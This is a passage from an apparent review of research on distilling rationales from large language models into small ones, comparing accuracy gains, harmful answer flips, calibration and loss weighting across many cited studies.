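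Poché and colleagues recommend using several scoring models and always including a baseline that only leaks the label. For explaining flips in a particular small model, the best scoring model is that model, retrained on the altered inputs.

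## What happens when the rationale is added to the input

Dhaini and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of rationales as input, and at first sight the rationales did very well. The team used 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and the 750 health claims of HealthFC, which medical experts had marked as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Four teacher models (GPT-4o mini, Llama3-70B, Gemma2-9B and a Mixtral model) each wrote a one-sentence explanation for every item, once from instructions alone and once after four worked examples, giving eight sets of explanations per dataset. The team fine-tuned and tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT using five-fold cross-validation. They also prompted three larger language models, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Llama 3.3 (70B), to classify the same items without fine-tuning.

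| Explanations added to the input | Change in accuracy, four fine-tuned encoders | Change in accuracy, three prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, written by the teachers | +8.3 to +19.4 points | −15.5 to −7.1 points |
| e-SNLI, written by people | about +29 | about +15 |
| HealthFC, written by the teachers | +3.7 to +7.0 | −7.6 to +5.2 |
| HealthFC, written by people | about +3 | about −9 |

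Each figure is an average over the models in its column, and the ranges cover the eight sets. The teachers' explanations helped the encoders in every set on both datasets. On HealthFC they helped more than human explanations did, though for most sets the standard deviation was about as large as the gain.

A deployed system couldn't count on these gains, because the teachers had seen the correct labels and didn't always follow the instruction not to hint at them. For example, the claim that masks can reduce coronavirus infections is labeled "supported". Llama3-70B wrote that the claim "is supported by the evidence", and Mixtral wrote that one sentence "supports the claim". Llama3-70B's explanations gave the encoders their largest gains on HealthFC and were the only ones that raised the prompted models' accuracy. But one published example per teacher isn't enough to tell whether such wording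 caused the gains, and Mixtral's explanations lowered the prompted models' accuracy despite similar wording.

The prompted models mostly did worse with the teachers' explanations. Dhaini and colleagues point out that these models had never trained on such text, and suggest that on e-SNLI the explanations clashed with the models' own reasoning. But human explanations on e-SNLI are just as logical in form, and the same models gained 15 points from them. The ban on hints may partly explain the drop. In one pair, the premise has a man reading a paper, the hypothesis has him holding a newspaper, and the label is entailment. The human explanation is that he is reading a newspaper, while Gemma2 wrote that the paper "could be a newspaper". A prompted model that takes "could be" literally should answer neutral. An encoder that trains on hundreds of Gemma2's sentences can learn that Gemma2 hedges even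 when the label is entailment.

The small encoders also had very few labels to learn from, as each trained on only 672 pairs. Human explanations raised their accuracy on e-SNLI by 29 points, so their average can't have been above 71% without explanations. In *What to Learn, and How*, BERT scored 89.7% after training on the full e-SNLI training set of more than half a million pairs. The best teacher's explanations brought the small encoders to 90% at most, roughly what they would have reached with plenty of labels. The published results are averages of accuracy and F1, so we can't tell how many right answers the explanations turned into wrong ones.

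### Facts instead of verdicts

A teacher model can supply background facts without the answer. *Generated Knowledge Prompting* (2021) is an early example, with GPT-3 as the teacher. For each task, Liu and colleagues wrote five worked examples, each pairing a question with a fact that makes it easier without answering it. For "penguins have [blank] wings", the fact was that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. They considered "Penguins have two wings" a poor example because it gives the answer away.

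GPT-3 then wrote up to 20 statements for each new question without seeing its answer. A second model read the question once alone and once with each statement, and the system chose the option that reached the highest probability in any of these readings:

answer = argmax over a of max over m of P(a | question, statement m)

where m = 0 stands for the question alone. This rule ignores statements that leave the model unsure, so a useless statement usually does no damage. It has no way to tell a true statement from a false one, however, and a false statement that makes the model 99% sure wins against a true one that makes it 90% sure.

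The second model was either T5-11b without any fine-tuning on the task, or a version of T5-11b that other researchers had fine-tuned for it. As a baseline, the team also had GPT-3 write 20 bare answers per question and used those in place of the facts. These are the accuracies on validation questions:

| Task and answering model | Question alone | With bare answers | With facts | GPT-3 answering directly |
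|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (missing numbers), T5-11b | 67.5% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 60.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, T5-11b | 39.9% | 51.8% | 47.3% | 71.6% |
| QASC (school science), T5-11b | 48.2% | 52.5% | 58.3% | 66.1% |
| CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned | 85.2% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 71.6% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, fine-tuned | 69.9% | 69.2% | 72.4% | 53.8% |
| QASC, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 66.1% |

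T5-11b gained 7 to 10.5 points from the statements, while the fine-tuned models gained 0.2 to 2.5. On the test questions, the fine-tuned models gained slightly more, 2.8 points on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 3.6 on QASC. None of them had trained with statements in the input, so this is condition C. A model trained with the statements might have used them better.

Every fine-tuned model in the table was 14 to 16 points more accurate than GPT-3, and GPT-3's bare answers made each of them slightly worse. GPT-3's facts still helped on two of the three tasks, so a teacher can supply something the small model lacks even when the teacher's own answers are less accurate. Bare answers beat facts only for T5-11b on CommonsenseQA, where GPT-3 was 32 points more accurate than T5-11b.

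Fine-tuning on the task also made models harder to distract. Adding random GPT-3 sentences unrelated to the question cut T5-11b's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 39.9% to 21.8% without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model went from 85.2% to 85.4%. That gain is larger than the one it got from the facts, so neither gain is distinguishable from noise.

On NumerSense, the gain depended on the size of both the answering model and the teacher, the model that wrote the statements. Smaller answering models gained more, and the smallest T5 with GPT-3's statements did as well as a 3-billion-parameter T5 without them. T5-11b gained 10.5 points with the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) as the teacher and 5.0 points with a 6.7-billion-parameter teacher. Teachers with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer gave no significant gain.

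The same group then asked whether a small model could learn to write the statements. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022), in *Rainier*, trained a model of 770 million parameters, first to imitate statements from a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and then by reinforcement learning. The reward came from a frozen question-answering model. If m₀ is that model's margin for the correct answer over the best wrong one without the statement, and m₁ is the margin with it, then

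reward = ½ × (tanh(m₁) − tanh(m₀))

The tanh function squeezes each margin into the range −1 to 1. When the graded flip is used as a training signal, the reward is near +1 for a confident beneficial flip, near −1 for a confident harmful flip, and near 0 for a statement that leaves a clear answer unchanged.

Adding Rainier's rationales to the input raised average validation accuracy from 55.1% to 60.4% on five commonsense datasets that Rainier had trained on, and from 39.6% to 41.5% on four that it hadn't. With rationales from the larger GPT-3, accuracy was slightly lower on the first group (59.5%) but clearly higher on the second (45.0%), so Rainier's advantage didn't carry over to new tasks. Three more datasets showed no gain. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the question-answering model had already trained on those datasets, and rationales add little once a model has learned the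 answers from labels.

The third study of this kind did train the small model on the added text. In *LOGIC*, Lee et al. (2024) studied stance detection, the task of classifying a comment as for, against or neutral towards a target such as electric cars. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only the target's name and asked for its definition, its real-world significance and the way people usually talk about it. BART, a model with 140 million parameters, received this text with the comment in both training and testing. Its validation F1, averaged over five seeds, rose from 77.2 to 79.4 with this text and to 78.2 with Wikipedia text on the same targets. GPT-3.5 Turbo saw neither the comment nor its label, so its text can't have leaked the answer.

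GPT-3.5 Turbo does poorly on this task itself. It scored between 47.5 and 53.5 on the test set, depending on the number of worked examples, while the final small model scored 79.5. The small model was also trained to generate reasoning that GPT-3.5 had written after being given the correct label. This extra training made almost no difference without the background text (77.1 against 77.2) but added 1.7 points with it. The background text raised F1 by 1.9 points on targets BART had not seen in training and by 2.5 points on targets it had seen. This is some evidence against the idea that the text fills gaps in knowledge, because unfamiliar targets should have needed it more.

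### What the harmful flips look like

An added statement can make a model's answer wrong without being false. In the *Generated Knowledge Prompting* study, two experts read up to 50 statements from each of two datasets, all of which had changed whether T5-11b answered correctly. The experts didn't know whether each statement had corrected the answer or made it wrong. They judged 93% of the statements that corrected an answer to be helpful. Of those that made an answer wrong, they judged 39% harmful and 21% helpful, leaving 40% neutral.

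Of the statements that misled the model and that the experts called harmful, 86% were factually wrong. Multiplying this by the share of harmful flips that the experts recognised shows that about a third of all harmful flips came from a statement that was both false and visibly harmful. Fact-checking would catch these but miss many of the others.

For Rainier, Liu and colleagues had three experts label statements in the same way. Of these statements, 420 had corrected an answer and 246 had spoiled one. The experts found 84% of the first group helpful and 62% of the second harmful. The totals can't be read as rates because the sample, at most 800 statements, must have consisted mostly of statements that had corrected or spoiled an answer. If 800 statements had been drawn at random, the net 174 corrected answers would imply a gain of about 22 points, but the measured gains averaged about 5 points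 on one group of datasets and 2 on the other. The 246 cases show that spoiled answers were common enough to find in quantity, but not what share of all answers they made up.

That share can be worked out for an older kind of rationale. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan took BERT models that had trained on full texts and let them read only the words that annotators had marked. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9%. For the remaining 26% of items, the model was wrong when it read only the marked words, yet it would have got 27% of them right from the full text. So the harmful flips were

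0.26 × 0.27 ≈ 7% of all items

and since the net gain was 5.8 points, beneficial flips must have been about 13%. The same trained model made both sets of predictions, so none of this is seed noise.

These highlights replace the text, though, while a generated rationale usually sits next to it. Much of the damage from highlights probably comes from what they leave out. When the team randomly deleted words from the highlights, the advantage over the full text was gone after about 40%, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A rationale added to the full question removes nothing from it, but can still draw attention to the wrong part.

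*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers 100 cases in which a written hint changed a model's answer to an image question from right to wrong. Most often, the hint pointed to a prominent object that had nothing to do with the answer. The next most common cases were those in which the hint was good but the model still failed, either because the question was too hard or because the model's answers were unstable. Only 6 of the 100 hints contained made-up details.

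To avoid training on bad highlights, Carton and colleagues also tried ignoring any highlight from which the model couldn't get the right answer. Accuracy didn't improve on any of their three datasets, going from 71.2% to 71.0% on MultiRC, from 91.5% to 90.6% on a fact-checking dataset and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI. This may be because the model had fewer highlights to learn from.

### Arguments for wrong answers

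The clearest measurements of how easily wrong reasoning changes a model's answer come from studies in which researchers deliberately generate that reasoning. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models, without fine-tuning them, on 2,052 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. They first instructed a model to argue for a wrong option in one, three, five or ten sentences. In a new session, the model answered the question without seeing the argument. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, introduced as reasoning that "supports another choice as correct", and asked again.

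The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, lost 17.5% of its right answers, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 97.3%. Larger Qwen models lost fewer (64.3% at 4 billion parameters and 39.3% at 9 billion), but Llama-3.3-70B still lost 75.8%. The length of the argument made little difference on average (48.4% for one sentence and 50.2% for ten), so a short wrong rationale isn't safe. Subject made a large difference, with the average loss across models ranging from 20.9% in elementary mathematics, where a model can check the argument, to 80.8% in moral disputes.

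A teacher's mistakes may also become more convincing as the teacher improves. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the argument that got the most models to change their answers. GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of these arguments and Llama-3.1-8B 3.7%. Which model was challenged still mattered far more than which model wrote the argument, explaining 76.7% of the variance compared with 12.0%.

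These rates describe a worst case, since every argument in the experiment is wrong and challenges an answer the model has already given. Like the 7.7% loss rate in the invented example, they are harmful flips divided by items previously right, but most rationales in that example would be sound. Some flips may also happen because the model is asked twice. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) pairs each challenge with a control prompt that only requests a final answer, but *Who Flips?* has no such control. Nikeghbal and colleagues also didn't test whether sound arguments correct wrong answers, so their results can't distinguish a model that weighs arguments badly from one that accepts any argument.

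A suggested answer can sway a model even without a rationale. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), three commercial models answered medical questions with a hint that named an option but gave no reasoning. They switched from their earlier answer to the hinted one in 72% to 82% of cases when the hint was wrong, and their accuracy was close to 100% when it was right.

A rationale that covers both sides only partly reduces the distortion caused by a one-sided one. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued for and against possible answers to commonsense questions, and 17 language models rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. An argument in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, and an argument against lowered the average rating of right answers by 1.1 to 1.7. With both arguments, right answers still lost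 0.3 to 0.6 points and wrong ones gained 0.2 to 0.3, which narrowed the gap between them. People's ratings of wrong answers also rose by about half a point when they read an argument in favour.

### When to expect help or harm

Few of these experiments count flips in both directions, so the conditions for help and harm have to come partly from accuracy figures.

| Study | Text in the input | Did the answering model train with it? | Evidence on flips |
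|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaini and colleagues | Explanations by teachers that saw the label | The encoders did, the prompted models did not | None, only accuracy and F1 |
| Liu and colleagues, on GPT-3's facts | Facts from GPT-3 | No | Expert judgements of up to 100 flips, no totals |
| Liu and colleagues, on Rainier | Facts from a small trained model | No | 420 beneficial and 246 harmful, in a selected sample |
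| Lee et al. | Background on the target | Yes | None, only precision, recall and F1 |
| *What to Learn, and How* | Human highlights in place of the text | No | About 13% beneficial and 7% harmful on MultiRC, by calculation |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | Arguments for wrong answers | No | Harmful flips only |

No study in the table counts both kinds of flip for a small model that trained with LLM-written rationales in its input.

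The net effect depends on the questions where the teacher and the label-only model differ, and on how often the small model follows the teacher there. Let v be the number of questions that only the teacher gets right and w the number that only the label-only model gets right. If the small model follows the teacher on a share f of the first group and a share g of the second, then

net gain = f × v − g × w

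This calculation ignores seed noise and cases where a sound rationale misleads. Suppose that in the invented example the teacher is right on 810 questions, of which the label-only model gets 680 right and 130 wrong. The teacher is then wrong on 100 questions that the label-only model gets right. The 90 beneficial flips mean that the small model follows the teacher on 69% of the 130 questions where doing so helps. The 60 harmful flips mean that it follows the teacher on 60% of the 100 questions where doing so hurts.

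If the small model followed 97% of both, as Llama-3.1-8B did, beneficial flips would rise to 126 and harmful flips to 97. The net gain would be 29 questions instead of 30, so accuracy would barely change even though harmful flips would increase by more than half.

A small model that follows good and bad rationales equally often, such as one that copies everything, gains only if the teacher is more accurate than it is. A less accurate teacher can still help if the small model uses its correct points more often than its mistakes. This probably explains why the fine-tuned models gained from GPT-3's facts but lost slightly from its bare answers, since a model can combine a fact with the question but can only accept or reject an answer. It presumably also explains why BART gained from a teacher that scored over 20 points below it.

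Added text also helps most when the small model has the most to learn. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that correct hints raised the accuracy of prompted models most where it was low to begin with. In fine-tuning, accuracy is similarly low when labels are scarce. The encoders made their large e-SNLI gains with 672 training pairs, and Lee et al. needed only 4,500 training examples, about a third of their training set, to pass the best earlier result on their benchmark. A team that already has a well-trained classifier and plenty of labels should expect gains closer to the zero to four points that *Generated Knowledge Prompting* reports for fine-tuned models.

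The other risk is a change in the text between training and use. BERT scored 89.7% on e-SNLI from the full text and 73.9% from human highlights alone, which it had never trained on. A BERT that had also trained on highlights scored nearly 100% with them, which Carton and colleagues attributed to label leakage, because the annotators had followed different instructions for each label. Neither figure can be used to predict what would happen with rationales from a teacher that doesn't know the answer. Lee et al. avoid the mismatch by giving the small model the same kind of label-free text in training and in use.

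## What happens when the small model learns to write the rationale

Zhu and colleagues, whose study produced the Willie Davis error, ran the broadest test of training a small model to write its own rationales. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets covering arithmetic, school science, commonsense, sentiment, topics, paraphrase, inference between sentences, word senses and pronouns. On each dataset, they compared a copy trained on 20,000 rationales from GPT-3.5 with a copy trained only on labels. Each copy answered by a vote of ten outputs.

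The copy trained on rationales was less accurate on 11 of the 18 datasets. It was more than 40 points better on all four arithmetic datasets (50.9 points on GSM8K) and also better on two sets of school science questions. Some losses were negligible, such as 0.2 points on product reviews. On QQP, where the model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, so at least 9.2% of the items were harmful flips.

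A rationale has less to add in topic labeling than in arithmetic, because choosing a label requires no intermediate results to write down, but the rationale can still contain errors.

Poor rationales don't seem to explain the losses. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on six datasets with three other small models, and also with rationales from two stronger teachers, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini. Each time, rationales still lowered accuracy on some tasks. The team also had GPT-4o check 360 of the original training rationales. It rated 359 as helpful, and a person judged the remaining one helpful too.

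On QQP and two other datasets, the team trained another copy to write meaningless placeholder tokens before the answer, as many as the average rationale had. Its accuracy was about the same as the label-only copy's, so the extra length alone did no harm. But placeholders are trivial to learn, so the test can't show whether real rationales hurt accuracy by misleading the model at test time or by dominating training.

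Zhu and colleagues then read 100 harmful flips. In 57, the rationale was illogical. For "Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because _ wakes up late", the model wrote that Jeffrey stays up because the other person wakes up late, then chose Hunter. In 18 cases the rationale made sense but missed the point, and in 23 it only restated the question, as with Willie Davis. In the other two, the answer contradicted the reasoning. Some of the 100 would probably have flipped with a new random seed anyway.

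### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Zhu and colleagues took the share of the ten votes as the confidence. They measured the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the N predictions into ten bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

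ECE = Σ (items in bin ÷ N) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Suppose in the invented example, the model trained with rationales gives 700 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 90% are right, and 300 answers with an average confidence of 70%, of which 60% are right. That adds up to its 810 right answers, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.065.

On GSM8K, the label-only copy had an ECE of 0.581 and the copy trained on rationales had 0.037. With rationales, calibration was better on 12 of the 18 datasets and accuracy was lower on 11, so at least five datasets had both.

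Across the datasets, the two changes lie close to a straight line (correlation 0.97):

ECE improvement = 0.7479 × accuracy gain + 0.0456

According to this line, rationales improve calibration unless they cost more than about 6 points of accuracy. Part of the link is built into the definitions, though. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so

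ECE improvement = accuracy gain − change in average confidence

On GSM8K, the accuracy gain was 0.509 and the ECE improvement 0.544. If both copies were overconfident throughout, average confidence fell by only about 0.035, so nearly all of the ECE improvement came from the accuracy gain.

### Predicting the gain

Zhu and colleagues argue that rationales help most on difficult tasks, and they offer two formulas for estimating the gain in advance. One measures difficulty by how much the untrained LLaMA-2-7B writes when it reasons about a task, after seeing three worked examples from other tasks:

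gain = 0.0029 × average rationale length − 0.5567

The formula predicts no gain at a length of 0.5567 / 0.0029 ≈ 192, a gain of 17 points at 250, and a loss of 12 points at 150. The unit is probably characters, since the paper gives an average of 32 tokens for one set of rationales on Winogrande, the dataset with the Jeffrey question, and 233 for another. If so, the break-even point is about two sentences.

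Length explains only about half of the variation in gain between datasets (correlation 0.71). The length of GPT-3.5's rationales is uncorrelated with the gain (0.001), so the formula can't be used with text from another model.

The other formula uses label-only accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.93 with the gain. Zhu and colleagues print it as

gain = 0.8031 × label-only accuracy + 0.6730

This can't be right, because it predicts a gain on every task, and a gain of 140 points where label-only accuracy is 90%. Their figure plots accuracy on a reversed axis, so a minus sign probably went missing:

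gain = 0.6730 − 0.8031 × label-only accuracy

With that correction, rationales stop helping at a label-only accuracy of about 84%. (The invented example also broke even at about 84%, but its flip rates were made up, so this is a coincidence.) Adding label-only accuracy to both sides gives

accuracy with rationales = 0.673 + 0.197 × label-only accuracy

In effect, the formula predicts that LLaMA-2-7B will score between 67% and 87% on any task after training on rationales. The high correlation comes largely from subtracting the label-only accuracy from a number that varies little.

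### Keeping the answer from getting lost in the loss

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, compared several ways of training on the same rationales. They collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase and reading comprehension. Hunyuan-turbo, a large commercial model, then explained the correct label of each training item, which produced 252,507 rationales. They used these to fine-tune Qwen1.5 chat models of several sizes. The scores below are averages over five groups of tasks, with three training runs each.

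| Training | Written at test time | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 24.0 | 62.9 | 78.4 |
| Label-only | Answer | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then answer | Rationale and answer | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Answer, then rationale | Answer | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate examples, one loss | Answer | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate examples, two losses | Answer | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

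Only the last arrangement beat label-only training, and it differs from the one above it only in how the loss is calculated. The usual loss is an average over all the tokens in a batch. If S is the summed loss and T the number of tokens, then

one loss = (S_answer + S_rationale) / (T_answer + T_rationale)

two losses = S_answer / T_answer + S_rationale / T_rationale

Suppose an answer has 2 tokens and its rationale has 198. With one loss averaged over all the tokens, the answer makes up 1% of the tokens, so nearly all of the training goes into wording rationales. The model can reach a low overall loss while choosing labels badly. With separate losses for the answer and the rationale, the answer's average counts as much as the rationale's, however long the rationale is. Hsieh and colleagues used this two-part loss with λ set to 1. When Shi and colleagues varied the weights, equal weights mostly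 worked best.

The gain over label-only training was 3.6 points for the smallest model but only 0.3 and 0.4 for the larger two, about the size of ordinary seed noise. However, the score was higher in all five task groups at all three sizes, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

Writing the rationale before the answer gave the worst results. Part of the problem arises at test time, because even the models trained with two losses did worse when they wrote a rationale first, by 11.5 points for the smallest, 7.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.7 for the largest. Shi and colleagues sampled 400 items that the 7-billion-parameter model got right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned first. These harmful flips occur within a single trained model, so differences in training seed can't explain them. In most of them, the model misread part of the text but then reasoned soundly.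 Shi and colleagues suggest that a rationale tends to discuss the whole text when the answer depends on one part of it, which creates more chances for misreading.

If anything, the data should have favoured rationales. Hunyuan-turbo saw the correct labels and was one of three language models that checked them. The team kept the labels the models agreed with and had people review the others, so the datasets probably contain more items than usual that a language model can explain.

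These results also contradict the corrected formula of Zhu and colleagues. It predicts that a model with a label-only score of 73.4 will gain about 8 points from learning to write the rationale first, but the smallest Qwen model lost 12.

Rationales helped more on unfamiliar tasks. Shi and colleagues trained models on every group of tasks except the one used for testing. On reading comprehension, the smallest model scored 15.0 without fine-tuning, 28.2 after fine-tuning on labels alone and 39.4 after fine-tuning with rationales, using two losses. The 7-billion-parameter model gained much less from rationales, scoring 81.4 with them and 80.8 with labels alone. With rationales, it still beat a 72-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned, which scored 80.0. Each result comes from a single run. Rationales may help more on new tasks because they also show a model how to read a text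 closely, whereas a label may teach it little beyond the task it belongs to.

### Lower error from explanations, and from scrambled ones

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. They tested each of the three ratings on six sets of conversations. In all 18 comparisons, the model trained on rationales as well as scores had a lower test loss than the model trained on scores alone. The test loss covered only the score.

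They also replaced the explanations with random words, using a mixture of the six sets and the naturalness rating. Averaging their results over seven test sets gives these reductions in squared error compared with label-only training:

| Text trained on alongside the score | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Real explanations | 31% |
| Random words taken from explanations for the same score | 16% |
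| Random words taken from all explanations | 14% |
| Random dictionary words | 6% |

So the vocabulary of the explanations, without any reasoning, produced nearly half of the benefit. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text acts as noise that keeps the model from overfitting. Their label-only models often began to overfit after the first pass through the data, while the models trained with explanations stayed stable. But overfitting can't be the whole reason, because the figures in the table come from models trained for only one pass.

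A lower test loss or squared error doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, and Shah and colleagues report neither accuracy nor flips. The training scores are also unusual. Each is the average of 12 scores from three language models, one of which also merged the 12 explanations into one. Training on explanations did reduce the squared error from 0.0175 to 0.0117 on 500 conversations that people had rated, so the models weren't only getting better at imitating other models.

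### Database queries

Writing a database query is closer to arithmetic, since a complex query can be built one part at a time. In *Rationalization Models for Text-to-SQL*, Rossiello, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to turn questions into SQL queries. The teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a plan followed by a series of intermediate queries. The team ran each final query and kept its rationale if the result was right.

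With two hand-written examples in its prompt, the teacher succeeded on 53% of the training questions. Reusing its verified rationales as examples raised this to 74%. For the remaining questions, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain the correct query, which brought the total to 99%. They then compared training on labels alone with training on the longest verified rationale for each question. The figures are the percentage of generated queries that returned the right result.

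| Training questions used | Target | Simple | Moderate | Challenging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | Query only | 72.0% | 54.5% | 42.8% | 64.0% |
| 74% | Rationale and query | 69.1% | 52.4% | 47.6% | 62.0% |
| 99% | Query only | 73.1% | 58.1% | 47.9% | 66.2% |
| 99% | Rationale and query | 73.4% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 67.4% |

The gain on challenging queries is about five points with both training sets. The percentages fit a group of about 145 queries, so the gain is seven queries in each case. The overall gain of 1.2 points is 19 of the 1,534 test questions. By McNemar's test, a net gain of 19 is significant only if fewer than about 94 questions (6%) changed between right and wrong. Two BERT models that are identical except for their random seed differ in correctness on about that share of items or more, so the overall gain may well be noise.

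The 74% rows are relevant to anyone who plans to discard unverified rationales. Doing so would give 62.0%, while label-only training on nearly all of the questions gives 66.2%.

### Stronger teachers and the untrained model

Some researchers have argued that a small model learns badly from a teacher much more capable than itself, an effect they call the capacity gap. If they are right, a team would have to try several weaker teachers to find the best one. Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had compared small models only with each other after training. When they included the models' scores on five mathematics benchmarks from before training, they found that most of the models had got worse, whichever teacher was used.

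The team then looked for tasks where small models had more to learn. They chose 15 difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which large models, when prompted with a few worked examples, beat small ones by more than 30 points on average. They compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, and a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length. Training consistently improved the small models on 11 tasks in the size comparison and on 10 in the reasoning-length comparison.

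In the comparison of sizes, the weaker teacher produced better results for the smallest models on 8 of the 11 tasks, as expected from the capacity gap, but this happened on only 2 of 10 in the comparison of lengths. Most results come from one run and about 100 test items. The team repeated four tasks with three seeds and found no reliable sign of a capacity gap, but none of the four was among those eight, which still rest on one run each.

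A much stronger teacher was still the better choice, mainly because it supplied more training data. On a task that asks for the brackets that close a sequence, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 training items and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. Their small models differed by 18.5 points on average. When the team trained on only the 44 items that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points.

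On three tasks just below the 30-point threshold, the effect of rationales depended strongly on the small model's starting accuracy. On multi-step arithmetic, rationales from the 72-billion-parameter teacher raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 27% to 89% but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 95% to 88%. The threshold hides this difference because it averages over small models of four sizes, so a team would do better to measure the gap between the teacher and its own small model.

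### What could reconcile the findings

| Study | Compared with | Rationale written before the answer at test time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Label-only model | Yes | Accuracy fell on 11 of 18 datasets and rose by over 40 points on arithmetic |
| Shi and colleagues, rationale then answer | Label-only model | Yes | Loss of 4 to 12 points |
| Shi and colleagues, two losses | Label-only model | No | Gain of 0.3 to 3.6 points |
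| Shah and colleagues | Label-only model | Not needed, only the score counts | Lower test loss in 18 of 18 comparisons |
| Rossiello and colleagues | Label-only model | Yes | Gain of 1.2 points, mostly on harder queries |
| Kajitsuka and colleagues | Small model before training | Yes | Consistent gains on 10 or 11 of 15 selected tasks |

Several of the disagreements disappear when the studies are compared against the same baseline. Kajitsuka and colleagues did no label-only training, so their gains show that rationales beat no training but leave open whether they beat labels. Shi and colleagues' results look similar when measured against no training. Learning to write the rationale first raised the smallest model's score by 37 points over the same model reasoning without any training, the 7-billion model's by 16 and the 32-billion model's by 7. Label-only training raised all three scores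 more. The difference in baselines also explains why the smallest models seem to gain most in one study and lose most in the other.

Task type explains much of the remaining variation in results. When the model writes its rationale before answering, the clear gains are on tasks that require intermediate results, such as arithmetic, tracking objects as people swap them, and possibly complex database queries. On classification, writing the rationale first mostly lowers accuracy, and the gains come from using rationales only in training.

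Shi and colleagues found that extra text in a shared loss lowered scores, but Shah and colleagues found that even scrambled text reduced error. Both results could occur because extra text weakens the training signal from the label, which is harmful if the label-only model is training at about the right strength and useful if it is training too hard. Shi and colleagues trained for five passes and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which protects a label-only model from overfitting. Shah and colleagues used one learning rate for all their models, and the label-only ones overfit. If this explanation is right, a label-only Mistral with a lower learning rate should close some of the gap.

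Tuning can change the size of the effect. When Zhu and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model, the loss on QQP shrank from 9.2 points to 4.7, while the gain on GSM8K stayed at 50.9.

The source of the labels may also matter. Shah and colleagues trained on scores and explanations from the same language models, so the two were unlikely to conflict. For TREC, GPT-3.5 had to guess a labeling convention that people wrote. A team could test this by training on the same items twice, once with human labels and once with the teacher's own, and comparing the effect of rationales in the two runs.

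## Why learning to write rationales can lower accuracy

Many small models lose accuracy when they learn to write a rationale before the answer, even when the training rationales are good. Task difficulty helps predict where this will happen but doesn't explain why. Researchers have run experiments on three possible causes. The small model may rely on its own faulty rationale, it may have learned from rationales whose author already knew the answer, or the rationales may be so long that it makes a mistake partway through. All three problems can occur with the same training set.

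### The answer depends on the model's own text

Su and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict from a person's health record whether they would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. The records are sparse, with about 18 of 1,167 possible diagnoses, test results and habits per person. Given each training record and its correct label, GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation of the label, either as a paragraph or in three steps.

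The team evaluated the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random person who developed dementia than to a random person who didn't. Random guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 |
| Paragraph, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 |
| Three steps, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 |

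The means cover 504 configurations, which combine the three targets with three training set sizes, four learning rates, two models and seven ways of sampling the output. The sampling settings reuse the same trained models, so the 504 configurations come from only 72 training runs, or 24 per target. The published p-values (below 10⁻⁵⁰) seem to be based on treating the configurations as independent, which would overstate the certainty. The gap is still large, since even the best model trained on rationales scored below the median label-only configuration (0.755).

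The error counts also give the flips between the best label-only model and the best model trained on paragraphs. On 853 test records, the label-only model made 124 mistakes and the paragraph model made 198. Su and colleagues report 119 records that only the label-only model got right, so there must be 45 that only the paragraph model got right (198 − 124 = 119 − 45). The harmful flip rate is therefore 14.0% and the beneficial flip rate is 5.3%. The label-only model's accuracy was 85.5%. The paragraph model's was 76.8%, slightly below the roughly 78% that a model would get by always predicting no dementia.

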